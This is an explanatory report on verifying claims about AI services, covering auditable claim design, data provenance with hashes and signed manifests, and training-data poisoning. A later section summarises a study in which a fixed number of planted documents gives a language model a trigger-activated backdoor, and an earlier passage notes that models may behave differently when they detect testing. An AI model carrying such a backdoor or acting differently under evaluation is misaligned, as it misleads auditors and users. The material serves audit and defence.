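# Verifiability of AI system behaviour as a basis for trust and standards

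## What it means to verify an AI service

An AI service is a product or public function that runs on an artificial intelligence model, such as a chatbot, a translation tool, or a program that sorts job applications or answers a company's email. Its provider may claim that the model never received customers' private files, or that its error rate stays below 1%. Verifying such a claim means checking whether it is true, using evidence that does not rely on the provider's word alone. A service is verifiable to the extent that someone other than its provider can do this.

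The provider supplies the model, the operator runs a service on it, and the verifier checks the claims either of them makes. One company is often both provider and operator. A verifier can be a customer, regulator, auditor or researcher, as long as it has its own evidence.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes the two because people can trust what does not deserve it. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, describes trust in an untrustworthy system as misplaced and mistrust of a trustworthy one as unjustified. Misplaced trust exposes people to harm, and unjustified mistrust keeps them from using good technology. The roadmap uses the term "justified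 trust" for when people trust a system that deserves it.

Philosophers further distinguish justified trust from well-grounded trust. In the encyclopedia's usage, trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. If a hospital studies careful test results and then buys a system with a hidden fault, its trust is justified but not well-grounded. Verification improves the evidence, so it can deliver justified trust in this narrower sense, which rises or falls with the evidence. This makes well-grounded trust more likely, but no check guarantees it.

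Researchers who study how people use machines call much the same thing calibrated trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Experimenters test this by varying a tool's reliability and measuring whether users' reliance on it rises and falls accordingly. If users rely on the tool just as much when it gets worse, their trust came from something else, such as a familiar brand.

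Opinion polls measure only how much people trust a group. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill cited a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures don't give anyone a reason to believe a particular doctor. O'Neill argued that evidence of trustworthiness is much harder to get, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. This is also the basic reason for wanting evidence that the claimant does not control.

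People usually trust a person or service to do a particular thing. Someone may sensibly trust a translation service with a menu but not with a contract. Verification likewise settles one specific claim at a time, never whether AI in general can be trusted.

Verification reduces how much trust an AI service requires and moves some of that trust to parties with less reason to mislead. Some trust is still needed because nobody can check everything. A customer who has confirmed which model is running still depends on the chip maker, the testing laboratory and the auditor. The objection that checking is the opposite of trusting therefore has less force in practice than it seems to. The encyclopedia's entry partly supports the objection, since it says that past some threshold, the more someone monitors another person, the less they trust that person. Many philosophical accounts also hold that people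 rely on objects such as alarm clocks rather than trust them, because an object can disappoint people but cannot betray them.

### How the idea reached AI

The best-known slogan about verification, "trust but verify", comes from arms control. It was a proverb that Ronald Reagan learned from his adviser Suzanne Massie, and it stood for collecting evidence that the other side was keeping a treaty. In accounting, an independent practitioner examines a company's figures and reports to the people who rely on them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out a safety case as a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that links the two.

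*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) applied these ideas to AI. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. The paper pointed out that air passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind the aircraft, not because of its publicity about safety. It wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. The claims it listed as typical vary widely in how easily they can be tested. A verifier could check a promise to follow a stated data policy against access records, but a promise to act in line with society's interests is too vague to be falsified.

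The group made ten recommendations, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, security features in AI chips, and public funding for academics' computing. It feared that without such measures, developers would cut corners on safety to get ahead of one another. It also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

The vocabulary has since become more exact, though not uniform. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. It uses "evaluation" to mean measuring or characterising a system, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. An audit can include both, and the paper grades the confidence an audit gives on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*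 (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, likewise treats verification as one party's ability to confirm what another says or does.

Engineers often use "verification" in a narrower sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as assessing whether a system works as specified. Formal verification is stricter and requires a mathematical proof that a program has some property, given certain assumptions. The difference matters to buyers because a provider can truthfully report that its own engineers "verified" a model even if no outsider has checked anything.

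Verification is part of a wider activity called assurance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2026), from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, keeps that definition. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from the American research organisation MITRE, uses a broader one that includes managing risk throughout a system's life. Repairing a fault is therefore part of assurance under MITRE's definition, while the UK definition covers only finding and reporting it.

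### The parts of a service

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts step by step until the model's outputs fit the training examples. A large language model has billions of weights. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference. During inference, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

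Most customers never have the model's weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send a request to another and get a reply. For example, the customer's software sends a document and receives a summary, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can run a copy of these "open-weight" models. The Singapore report estimates that open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones by 3 to 12 months.

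The model is only one component of an AI service. The operator adds standing instructions, content filters and an interface, and may give the model tools. A system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code, is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* stresses that agents carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. A wrong answer in a chat window does harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can send an email to the wrong address before anyone can stop it.

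Almost every method of checking uses two tools from cryptography, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Under the common formula SHA-256, the fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two parties can compare fingerprints to tell whether they hold the same file without sending it to each other. A digital signature shows which key holder vouched for a file and that nobody has altered the file since. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

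Hashes and signatures do not establish that a file's contents are true, since a signed statement can still be false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that they protect the entries in a log but cannot reveal an event that nobody entered.

### Disclosure without verification

Suppose a hospital buys a service that summarises patients' letters. The provider publishes an accurate 200-page document that lists the sources of the training data, names the model version and reports that 97% of summaries in its tests had no serious error. The service is highly transparent, because transparency means disclosing information, whether or not anyone can check it. But the hospital cannot confirm any of this information, because it has no access to the data, the weights or the test letters.

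A doctor notices that one summary left out an allergy, and the 200 pages do not help her find out why. The service lacks explanation, an account of what led to a particular output. When she submits the same letter again, the allergy appears. The service also lacks reproducibility, because repeating the procedure does not give the same result.

There are other cases in which a service can have one of the four properties without another. An auditor under a duty of confidentiality could examine the test letters, rerun the test and report that the 97% figure holds, which would verify the claim with almost no public disclosure. A chatbot will give fluent reasons for its answer to anyone who asks, but those reasons are further output, and a separate check is needed to establish whether they match the computation behind the answer. A service can also be reproducible and still give the same wrong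 answer every time.

In 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued that disclosure alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable AI systems. Providers have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential, and much of the rest requires expertise to interpret. Public accounts of a test, they add, rarely specify its exact conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Disclosure is still useful because a verifier has very little to test if a provider publishes nothing.

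Disclosure can also fail when the evidence is sound but people cannot use it. O'Neill's example was the medical consent form, which patients sign but often cannot understand. The form protects the doctor from liability and gives the patient no basis for judgement. She also observed that over twenty or thirty years of stricter accountability in public life, trust in the people held to account had fallen. This is a correlation, and O'Neill allowed that some of the distrust was a fair response to malpractice, but it counts against the assumption that more checking by itself brings more trust. CDEI similarly distinguishes the information problem of finding out whether a system is trustworthy from the communication problem of getting the evidence to people in a form they can use.

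### Why AI is harder to check than ordinary software

If a bank's conventional software refuses every loan above a certain multiple of income, somebody wrote that rule, and an inspector with the source code can find it. A language model's tendency to refuse, or to leave out an allergy, is spread across a vast number of weights that no person set by hand, so the inspector can't find a line of code that produces it. There is usually also no complete specification for a system that people use for thousands of different tasks, so nobody can fully answer whether it works as specified.

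Outputs also vary between runs, because the software often picks each fragment of text partly at random. Turning the randomness off reduces the variation but does not always eliminate it. Computers that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently, and a tiny difference can change which fragment is picked when two are nearly tied. A verifier therefore learns little from one good answer. If a fault appears at random in one run out of a hundred, a tester who makes ten runs will miss it about nine times in ten.

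Through an API, a verifier sees only inputs and outputs, and the provider can replace the model, or a filter around it, without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. Yet Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* (2026), reports from a meeting of assurance specialists that most of their work still happens before a system goes into use, and that customers request monitoring afterwards less than any other service.

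AI services are harder to verify than ordinary web services, although both run on distant machines and can change overnight. A company can settle most doubts about an ordinary web service by showing an inspector the code. If an AI provider hands over its model's weights, the inspector learns which model the provider has but still cannot tell from the weights how it will behave. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which Singapore AISI counts among the practical obstacles that safety testers now face.

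### Four questions

A verifier can ask what data went into any AI service, which model is answering, what it did, and how it will behave. For the hospital, these four questions might take the following form.

| Question | A claim the hospital might hear | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What data? | "We trained the model on no patient records without consent." | Whether that model is the one now in use |
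| Which model? | "Version 4 writes every summary." | What the surrounding software did with the summaries |
| What did it do? | "The service sent no letter outside the hospital in March." | Whether April will be the same |
| How will it behave? | "Fewer than 1 summary in 100 will omit an allergy." | How it handles letters unlike those in the test |

Verifying one aspect of an AI service does not verify the others. A provider with impeccable data records might still quietly serve a cheaper model, and a verifier might confirm the model without knowing what an agent built on it has done. Questions about data, the model and past actions concern facts, so good enough records or measurements can in principle settle them. Claims about future behaviour are forecasts, which evidence can make more or less probable but cannot settle.

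All four also depend on how the claim is worded. In Zhao's analysis, "Our agent is safe" is not an auditable claim because it does not specify a policy, a period, a set of records or a rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

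## How to write a claim that can be checked

A verifier can check a claim only if its wording makes clear what evidence would count against it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao defines a claim as auditable when its author has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

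### The four elements

The policy is the standard the actions must meet. Its version matters because companies revise their policies, and an agent that followed the March version may have broken the April one.

The actions and period set the claim's scope. A figure without a scope can mislead as badly as an adjective. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the underlying model was good only at classifying academic writing. If the advertisement had said "98% on academic essays", a buyer would have known what to test, and a blogger would have known to choose another tool. The FTC's final order lets Workado advertise accuracy only if it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and requires the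 company to keep that evidence.

The verifier must also be able to obtain the records. The claim names their writers because how far anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Checking what an agent did requires a record of the run, since its configuration file shows only what it could do.

The decision rule specifies which findings lead to which verdict. Both sides agree on it before they open the records, so that neither can choose a convenient interpretation after seeing the results.

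Zhao adapted these elements from *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, a standard from the international auditing standards board (IAASB) that accountants use for checking things other than company accounts. Accountants normally accept such a job only if the criteria are suitable and they expect to obtain the evidence they need. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria. If the evidence turns out to be insufficient partway through, the client may not switch to a less demanding check.

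The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition because "safe" is too vague. Even with ten million log entries, an auditor would not know what to look for, and the operator could dismiss any bad entry by saying it had meant something else by "safe".

European consumer law now treats environmental advertising in much the same way. Since 27 September 2026 it has prohibited generic green claims unless the seller can show officially recognised excellent performance. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) gives "climate-friendly packaging" as an example of a generic claim. The more specific "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is allowed if the seller has evidence for it.

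### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao's three verdicts apply to a claim that every action within its scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted when the records show that at least one of these actions broke the policy. It is supported when every recorded action in scope complied and there is evidence that none are missing from the records. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

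Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Suppose a hospital claims that its summarising service sent no letters outside the hospital in March. If the hospital's mail server has an authentic record of the service sending even one letter to an outside address that month, the claim is false, however many other records are missing.

Now suppose there is no such record, and the service's own log lists 4,000 letters, all internal. The service may have sent only those letters, or it may also have sent one outside and not logged it. A verifier who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there was an outside letter, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so only "undecidable" is safe. Zhao proves this on the assumption that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that independent record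 keepers are accurate. To reach "supported", the verifier needs a record that would include any outside letter, such as the log of a mail server that all outgoing letters have to pass through.

Some violations are omissions, and these need more evidence to prove. If the policy requires a doctor's approval for each letter, a missing approval shows a violation only if the file is complete for that period. If a fault has erased part of the file, the auditor gives the verdict as undecidable and reports the lost records as a separate failing.

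A badly designed log can make a claim impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a policy depends on a field the log lacks, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if a log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether anyone approved an action, however many entries it has.

When scoring companies' promises, it is easy to confuse "undecidable" with "contradicted". In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the text gave no decidable criteria for whether a company had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. For the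 security of model weights it was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A zero meant only that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence, so most of those zeros are probably "undecidable" in Zhao's terms. A company with excellent security would have scored zero if it had published nothing about it.

### Six common claims

Zhao applies the definition to six claims that operators often make about their agents.

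| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Records of each run identify the model, its tools and its controls, and these match the documented versions | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged." | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
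| "A person approves every external transmission." | A separate server recorded a person's approval of each action and its details, valid when the action ran | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, applied to the action and approval records | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures checked against a copy of the log's fingerprint that another party holds; completeness checked against a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
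| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | Named versions of the system and the test; results for each data source beside a trivial baseline; a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new setting |

Better record-keeping would not remove most of the entries in the last column. An approval shows that someone with access to an account pressed a button, but no log can establish that the person read the email first. "Tamper-proof" is the wrong word for signatures and hashes, which reveal changes but do not prevent them.

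The last claim in the table shows why a test score needs a baseline. An agent is over-privileged when it has more permissions than its task requires. Zhao's example is a set of rules for detecting over-privilege, scored on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six sources.

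Zhao has not tested how well auditors can use the method. The paper's worked example, about a firm whose agent emails documents, uses records created for teaching.

### An invented example: the benefits assistant

Suppose a company supplies and runs an assistant that advises a city's residents on benefits and can submit applications for them. The company advertises it as "private, accurate and safe". The city's auditor and the company rewrite this promise as four claims. Version 1 of the contract defines the terms used in the claims. For example, a "serious error" is advice that would lead a resident to miss a benefit they qualify for or claim one they do not. "Tuning" is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

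| Question | Claim, with scope and period | Records and their writers | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | "No resident's conversation from before 1 February went into tuning version 3.2 for the city." | All files that the tuning run opened (a cloud host the city hired); archive of conversations (the city) | Contradicted if any file contains 20 consecutive words a resident typed; supported if both sets of records are complete and no file does |
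| Model | "Version 3.2 wrote every answer that residents received in March." | All answers delivered (the city's gateway); a signed statement with each answer of which model was running (the server's processor) | Contradicted if one valid statement names another model; supported if every answer has a valid statement naming version 3.2 |
| Actions | "In March the assistant submitted no form without the resident's prior approval." | All forms received (the benefits office); approvals on the city's sign-in page (the city's identity team) | Contradicted if one form from the assistant has no approval in a complete file; supported if the office's list is complete and every form has one |
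| Behaviour | "From April to June, fewer than 3% of version 3.2's answers in English will contain a serious error." | All answers delivered (the city's gateway); marks from two benefits advisers (chosen by the auditor) | In a random sample of 1,000 answers, supported at 20 errors or fewer and contradicted at 40 or more |

Any other result is undecidable. The company does not write any of the records used to decide the claim, although it would be the cheapest source for most of them.

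The data claim covers only the tuning because the company bought the underlying model from another developer and has no records of its original training. A claim about that training could not be checked. The 20-word rule lets the auditor search by computer, but the search will miss any conversation that someone paraphrased before using it.

The behaviour claim needs a different kind of rule, because one wrong answer does not contradict a claim about a rate. If the true error rate were exactly 3%, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 30 errors. The chance of 20 or fewer would be under 5%, as would the chance of 40 or more. With 21 to 39 errors, a sample of this size can't show whether the true rate is above or below 3%. If the two advisers each spend five minutes on every answer, marking 1,000 answers takes about 170 hours of their combined time. A sample of 10,000 would narrow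 the inconclusive range to roughly 2.7–3.3%, but marking it would take about 1,700 hours.

The company makes this claim in March as a forecast, and the sample shows in July whether it was correct, with a small known risk of error. The auditor will also need to renew the model claim for April to June. Otherwise, nobody can tell which answers came from version 3.2.

### Narrow claims and broad ones

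The four claims are checkable, but they cover much less than the advertisement did. A resident who reads "private" probably wants to know whether the company's staff can read her conversations and how long it keeps them, and the data claim covers neither. The accuracy claim is an average, so it can hide a high error rate on one topic. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled answers concern disability benefits and all 20 errors fall among them, the assistant misleads 40% of the people who ask about disability benefits and still passes. Calling the assistant "safe" would cover all of these concerns, but no evidence could settle whether that claim is true.

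Researchers who build tests for language models have the same difficulty with construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 such tests in *Measuring what Matters*. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

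The IAASB standard for accountants provides a partial answer. Under it, criteria are complete only if they omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions. When a client asks for a report on one part of its work, the accountant may also consider whether more important parts with worse results are going unreported. By that standard, the benefits claims need at least separate error rates for disability questions and for questions in languages other than English.

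Printing the limits beside the claim also helps. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes stating what each piece of evidence cannot establish, because readers otherwise assume too much. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, gives the example of a dataset item with the status "accepted", which later readers take to mean "true". The city could keep "private" as a heading if the data claim and a list of what it omits appear directly underneath.

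But filling in a form is not enough to make a claim checkable. When Brandes tested an automatic checker for decision records, the checker accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty.

### Will providers promise only what is easy to measure?

If buyers accept only checkable claims, providers may stick to what they can easily measure, or stop promising anything. Environmental advertising, where companies already face demands for proof, offers some evidence. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* (2024) cites a survey of 1,400 sustainability executives by the consultancy South Pole, which found that 58% of companies were deliberately cutting their climate communications because of regulation and scrutiny. According to Grist, an environmental news site, the share was highest, at 82%, in France, where the law explicitly limits greenwashing.

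The NewClimate Institute, a research group, doubts this trend exists. It has analysed more than 70 corporate climate strategies since 2022 and has not found companies retreating from well-supported statements. Danone, for example, stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral and pledged to cut methane emissions from its fresh milk by 30% by 2030. The institute also objects that nobody independently checked the survey's answers. However, the institute's sample is small, and it does not count dropping an unsupported claim as going quiet. Both findings could be right if companies say less under scrutiny and much of what they drop had little support.

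In that case buyers lose less than the objection implies, because a promise that nobody can test gives them little to rely on. They do lose something when a provider avoids a subject that matters. The best remedy is for buyers to choose the claims. Under the IAASB standard, a check is also more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended users helped select the criteria. The city can put disability questions on its list even if the company would not have raised them, and if the company refuses to answer, the city benefits from knowing that before signing.

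Banning vague wording is not enough, because someone still has to check the specific claims that replace it. E&E News' *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* reports that the EU spent years building a two-part system, and that only the part containing the ban survived. Some things that matter can also never be stated as checkable claims. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues described verifiable claims as only one part of trustworthy development.

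Pressure to look good can also affect the records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. A well-written claim does not protect against this if the people being judged keep the only records.

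## How to trace data from its source to the model

The benefits company claims that no resident's conversation from before 1 February was used to tune version 3.2. To check this, the city's auditor has to trace every file from its source to the finished model. She needs the data's provenance, which is the record of where each piece of data came from, who changed it, and which model was trained on it.

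### Building the record

For each dataset, the company records who made it, when and where it got its copy, which licence applies, and what the people who wrote the data or appear in it agreed to. If the tuning data is 400 question-and-answer files that the city's advisers wrote under a contract that permits this use, the company needs little more than the contract and a list of the files.

Permission is harder to trace for text from the web, because developers rarely ask each author. They look instead at robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. The team behind Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss public institutions, used these files to find out who had opted out (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They fetched robots.txt as of January 2025 from each reachable site among the million English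 and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and 4% of the multilingual ones. If no robots.txt was available, they treated the text as usable. Their record therefore shows that an owner had not objected, which is weaker than consent.

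Next, the company computes a hash of each file and signs the list. Sigstore, a widely used signing service, makes this easier by tying short-lived keys to identities people already have, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends logging the dataset hashes before training begins, so that nobody can later rewrite the list to suit the result.

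Cleaning then changes the files, so they no longer match the signed hashes. The company therefore logs the input hash, the program's version and settings, and the output hash for every step. Anyone with the input and the program can then repeat the step and compare the output hash with the logged one. Log entries need to be specific. The Apertus team, for example, replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, but not in mathematics and code, where the filter raised too many false alarms. A log entry that read only "personal data removed" would have left out that exception.

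A signed manifest ties the final files to the model. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), it should identify the dataset versions, the training code, the software environment, the settings, the type of chip, and the run's times and logs. It should also contain the hash of the finished weights, so nobody can attach a good record to a different model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a working system for models adapted from DeepSeek-V4. The system writes a manifest at each of five stages, from training to deployment and testing. It stores one copy in a central registry and another beside the files, so a later user can find a model's history without the registry.

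Many services also look up documents while they run and give the model relevant passages along with the user's question. The training manifest does not cover these documents. If the benefits assistant retrieves last year's rent limits, it will give wrong advice even if the company documented its tuning well. The operator therefore needs a signed, dated list of the documents in the collection and a log of which versions the service used for each answer. Some tools already produce part of this record. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes one that inventories a running service, including its retrieval system, and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved.

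### One altered file

Suppose file 212 gives the savings limit for housing support as 16,000, and someone changes it to 6,000. The tuned assistant now turns away residents who qualify. Three parties kept records. The city signed the hashes of the files it supplied. The company's cleaning program logged each file's hash before and after cleaning. The cloud host that the city hired recorded the hash of every file the tuning run opened.

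| When someone changed the figure | Where the mismatch appears |
|---|---|
| After the city signed, before cleaning | The city's hash differs from the cleaning log's input hash |
| After cleaning, before tuning | The cleaning log's output hash differs from the host's hash |
| In the archive, after tuning | The archived file's hash differs from the host's hash |
| Before the city signed | Nowhere |

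If the change came after cleaning, the auditor might find that the cleaning log's output hash for file 212 begins 91c4, while the host's begins e07b. The other 399 files match. The hashes show which file changed and between which two steps, but not what changed, so she has to compare saved copies of both versions to find the missing digit. She also depends on the host to have written the tuning record, because the company could have entered the correct file's hash and trained on the altered one.

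With 400 files, she can compare the two lists line by line. For very large collections, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a hash tree. A program hashes the file hashes in groups, then hashes the results in the same way until one root hash remains, which the trainer signs. Changing any file changes the root. If the tree is built from pairs, a verifier with both versions of the tree can follow the mismatch down one level at a time and find the altered file among a billion in about 30 steps.

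None of this helps if the figure changed before the city signed. Every hash matches, and the model has learned the wrong limit.

### Integrity and truthfulness

Hashes and signatures protect a record's integrity, which means that the record hasn't been changed since it was made. They don't ensure that it was truthful in the first place.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives an example from open-weight models. People often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper machines, and they are usually not the model's developers. A signature on the compressed file does not show that it was made faithfully from the original, because someone could insert a hidden flaw and still produce a valid signature. To check this, a verifier has to repeat the compression and compare hashes. This is feasible for at least some steps. In a pilot, the researchers repeated an earlier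 file conversion and reproduced the published file bit for bit.

Recomputation cannot establish that a licence was valid or that a savings limit was correct, so someone has to check these against sources outside the records. An adviser can compare a sample of files with the regulations, and an auditor can ask a publisher whether it granted the licence. These checks are worthwhile because errors are common even in popular datasets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections.

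Detailed disclosure shows outsiders what to check. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, describes a policy of excluding "sharealike" data, whose licence requires anyone who adapts it to release the result on the same terms. Yet it lists the licence for one speech dataset, People's Speech, as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", where SA stands for share-alike. The institute states that it used only the compliant parts of two other mixed collections. It includes no such note for People's Speech, though it may have done the same there. A reader can spot this discrepancy in minutes, but resolving it would require an explanation from the institute or access to the files.

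### Poisoned data

Even an accurate record can describe harmful data. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The change is often a backdoor, which shows only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests can miss it.

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. It trained every size on about 20 tokens of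 text per weight, a standard ratio, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the largest models. It also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that ratio. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016%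 of the training tokens.

The same pattern held for tuning, which matters more to a buyer like the city. The team tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model tested was small by commercial standards, so the results do not show that anyone can take over a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

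Still, the finding rules out spot checks as a defence. If the largest model's documents averaged 1,000 tokens, it was trained on about 260 million of them. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. Automatic screening covers every file, but researchers showed in 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. Hashes do not stop poisoning either, since an attacker can edit a web page before anyone collects it. But if an operator later learns that an attacker controlled a certain website in May, file-level provenance records show whether the model was trained on its pages.

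### The records in use in 2026

Five kinds of record are in use, and they answer different questions.

| Means | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | Origin, contents, licence and intended uses, in prose | Whether the description matches the files |
| Bill of materials | A machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product | How anyone produced or changed them |
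| Model signing | Who vouched for a model file, and whether it has changed since | Which data went into it, unless a signed manifest comes with it |
| Content credentials (C2PA) | The origin and edits of an image, video or sound file | Anything about files without credentials |
| Open training data | The data or the means to rebuild it, usually with the training code | Whether exactly this data produced the weights |

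Documentation is the oldest of these and is still patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which found that only 44.2% of the models had a model card, the standard page describing a model.

Bills of materials come from ordinary software, where they let a company find every product that contains a faulty component. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, report that an American executive order and purchasing rules made these bills a de facto requirement. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have extensions for models and datasets. However, *Agentic process evidence* points out that a bill of materials can name a model without showing which tools produced a change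 or whether a person reviewed it.

Model signing works well for its narrow purpose, but the chain of provenance often breaks once someone else modifies the file. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, as of October 2026 there was generally no way to independently verify that a compressed copy came from a signed original. The paper proposes that whoever compresses the model sign a manifest of the inputs they used, so that others can repeat the compression.

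Under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or editing program can attach a signed history, called a content credential, to a picture. A developer can use these credentials to sort images by origin. A screenshot loses the history, so a missing credential doesn't show where an image came from. *AEX* (2026) notes that the standard covers the history of media files, not exchanges with a language model. The standard would therefore add little to a benefits assistant that handles only text.

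Outsiders can trace data most fully when the training data is open. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanied the release of models with up to 32 billion weights, along with all their training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the sources of the 100 billion tokens used in its middle training stage, including those that make up as little as 0.25% of the total. The Apertus team released its training code, its checkpoints and the scripts that rebuild its data. It also published a small set of poisoned examples that it had planted for research.

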